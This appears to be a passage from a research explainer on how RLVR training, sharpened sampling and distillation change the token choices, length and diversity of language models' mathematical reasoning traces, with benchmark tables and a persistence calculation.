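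It also nearly doubled the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text can have a very high probability without being good. The experiment shows that this practical version of sharpening can't replace training on hard problems, but it doesn't rule out sharpening as a description of RLVR, because ten rewrites per block may be too few to get close to the sharpened distribution when traces are long.

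### Where training changes the choice of tokens

Most tokens in a solution are nearly certain given the text before them. After "4 × 12 =", a competent model puts almost all the probability on "48". At other points several continuations are plausible, such as setting up an equation or trying small cases. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures this uncertainty, where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible next token. It is 0.06 when two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.69 when they are equally likely.

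*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) links high-entropy tokens to branching decisions and finds that RLVR's effect is concentrated at those tokens. Sharpening acts on similar places. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sharpened distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few uncertain points, which tend to cluster.

To test how much these decisions matter, Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran their base model and its RLVR version side by side on 120 AIME problems. They used the RLVR model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. To limit contamination, they had removed the AIME 2022 and 2023 problems from the RLVR training data.

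| Method | Accuracy, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the fixed first word | 13.2 |
| Same first word, base model's most probable token wherever the models disagree | 14.7 |
| RLVR model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.4 |
| RLVR model | 19.3 |

The program took about 4% of tokens from the RLVR model and recovered 90% of its gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). A fixed first word recovered 35% of the gain, a smaller effect than the best openings had on Olmo-3-7B. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later replacements, so the timing or content of those replacements must matter.

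Borrowing 4% of the tokens affects the answers more than that small share suggests. As with the hybrids of Venhoff and colleagues, the program uses the trained model at every step, and each borrowed token affects everything after it. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the RLVR model's 6,504.

The mixed method also avoided some of the narrowing. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RLVR model. It used more computation per attempt, but the result suggests that a model can keep most of the accuracy gain from RLVR while losing less variety.

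### How the set of traces changes

Pass@k measures which problems a model can solve, but not how many different ways it can solve them. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) drew 256 answers per problem from base, distilled and RLVR models on three mathematics contests. The models included R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 14B, which Harrasse and colleagues also study. Matsutani's team grouped traces with similar wording and counted the groups separately for correct and incorrect answers.

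RLVR reduced the number of distinct traces, both correct and incorrect. Distillation added distinct correct traces but left most of the incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning after distillation removed many of those incorrect traces, which may be why developers often use the two in that order.

Accuracy affects these counts. A model that is right in 5% of 256 attempts can have at most 13 groups of correct traces, while one that is right half the time can have 128. Some of the increase under distillation, and some of the drop in groups of incorrect traces under RLVR, would therefore occur in any model that improved. The drop in groups of correct traces under RLVR is stronger evidence, because the model produced more correct traces but they fell into fewer groups.

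Matsutani and colleagues also analyzed individual sentences. They used a separate embedding model to turn each sentence into a vector, then clustered the sentences from all the models into 2,000 types, so that each trace became a path from type to type. When they ranked the types by how often a model used them, frequency fell roughly exponentially with rank. RLVR made this decline about 2.5 times as steep, and distillation made it about a third as steep. If frequency fell tenfold over 300 ranks in a base model, it would fall tenfold over 120 ranks after RLVR and over 900 after distillation.

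RLVR models thus rely on a few kinds of sentence as hubs, while distilled models spread their reasoning over many kinds. Length may explain part of this wider spread, since distilled models write much longer traces and have more chances to use rare kinds.

### What different sampling could do to the inferred states

These patterns come from the text alone, because the embedding model had no access to the activations of the models that wrote it. They still match part of what Harrasse and colleagues found. The number of states rises sharply in the two distilled Qwen models and only slightly in QwQ-32B. The distilled Llama model doesn't fit this pattern.

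A change in sampling could also raise persistence without changing how a model processes text. Suppose a base model writes two kinds of trace. Short traces have 6 sentences, and the state stays the same in 3 of 5 transitions. Long traces have 31 sentences, and the state stays the same in 27 of 30 transitions. Now suppose fine-tuning only changes how often the model writes each kind.

| Share of long traces | Persistence over all transitions |
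|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.89 |

Persistence rises by 0.17, although each trace produces the same activations and states as before. Harrasse and colleagues found an increase of 0.12 in the Llama pair.

Sharpened sampling can test this because it changes which traces a model writes without changing its weights. An analyst could fit the switching model to ordinary and sharpened traces from one base model, with the same number of sentences and states in both fits. Any difference in persistence would have to come from the choice of traces. This test wouldn't be enough for distilled models, because they write solutions that their base models would almost never sample. The crossed design, in which a distilled model and its base model process the same text, suits that comparison better.
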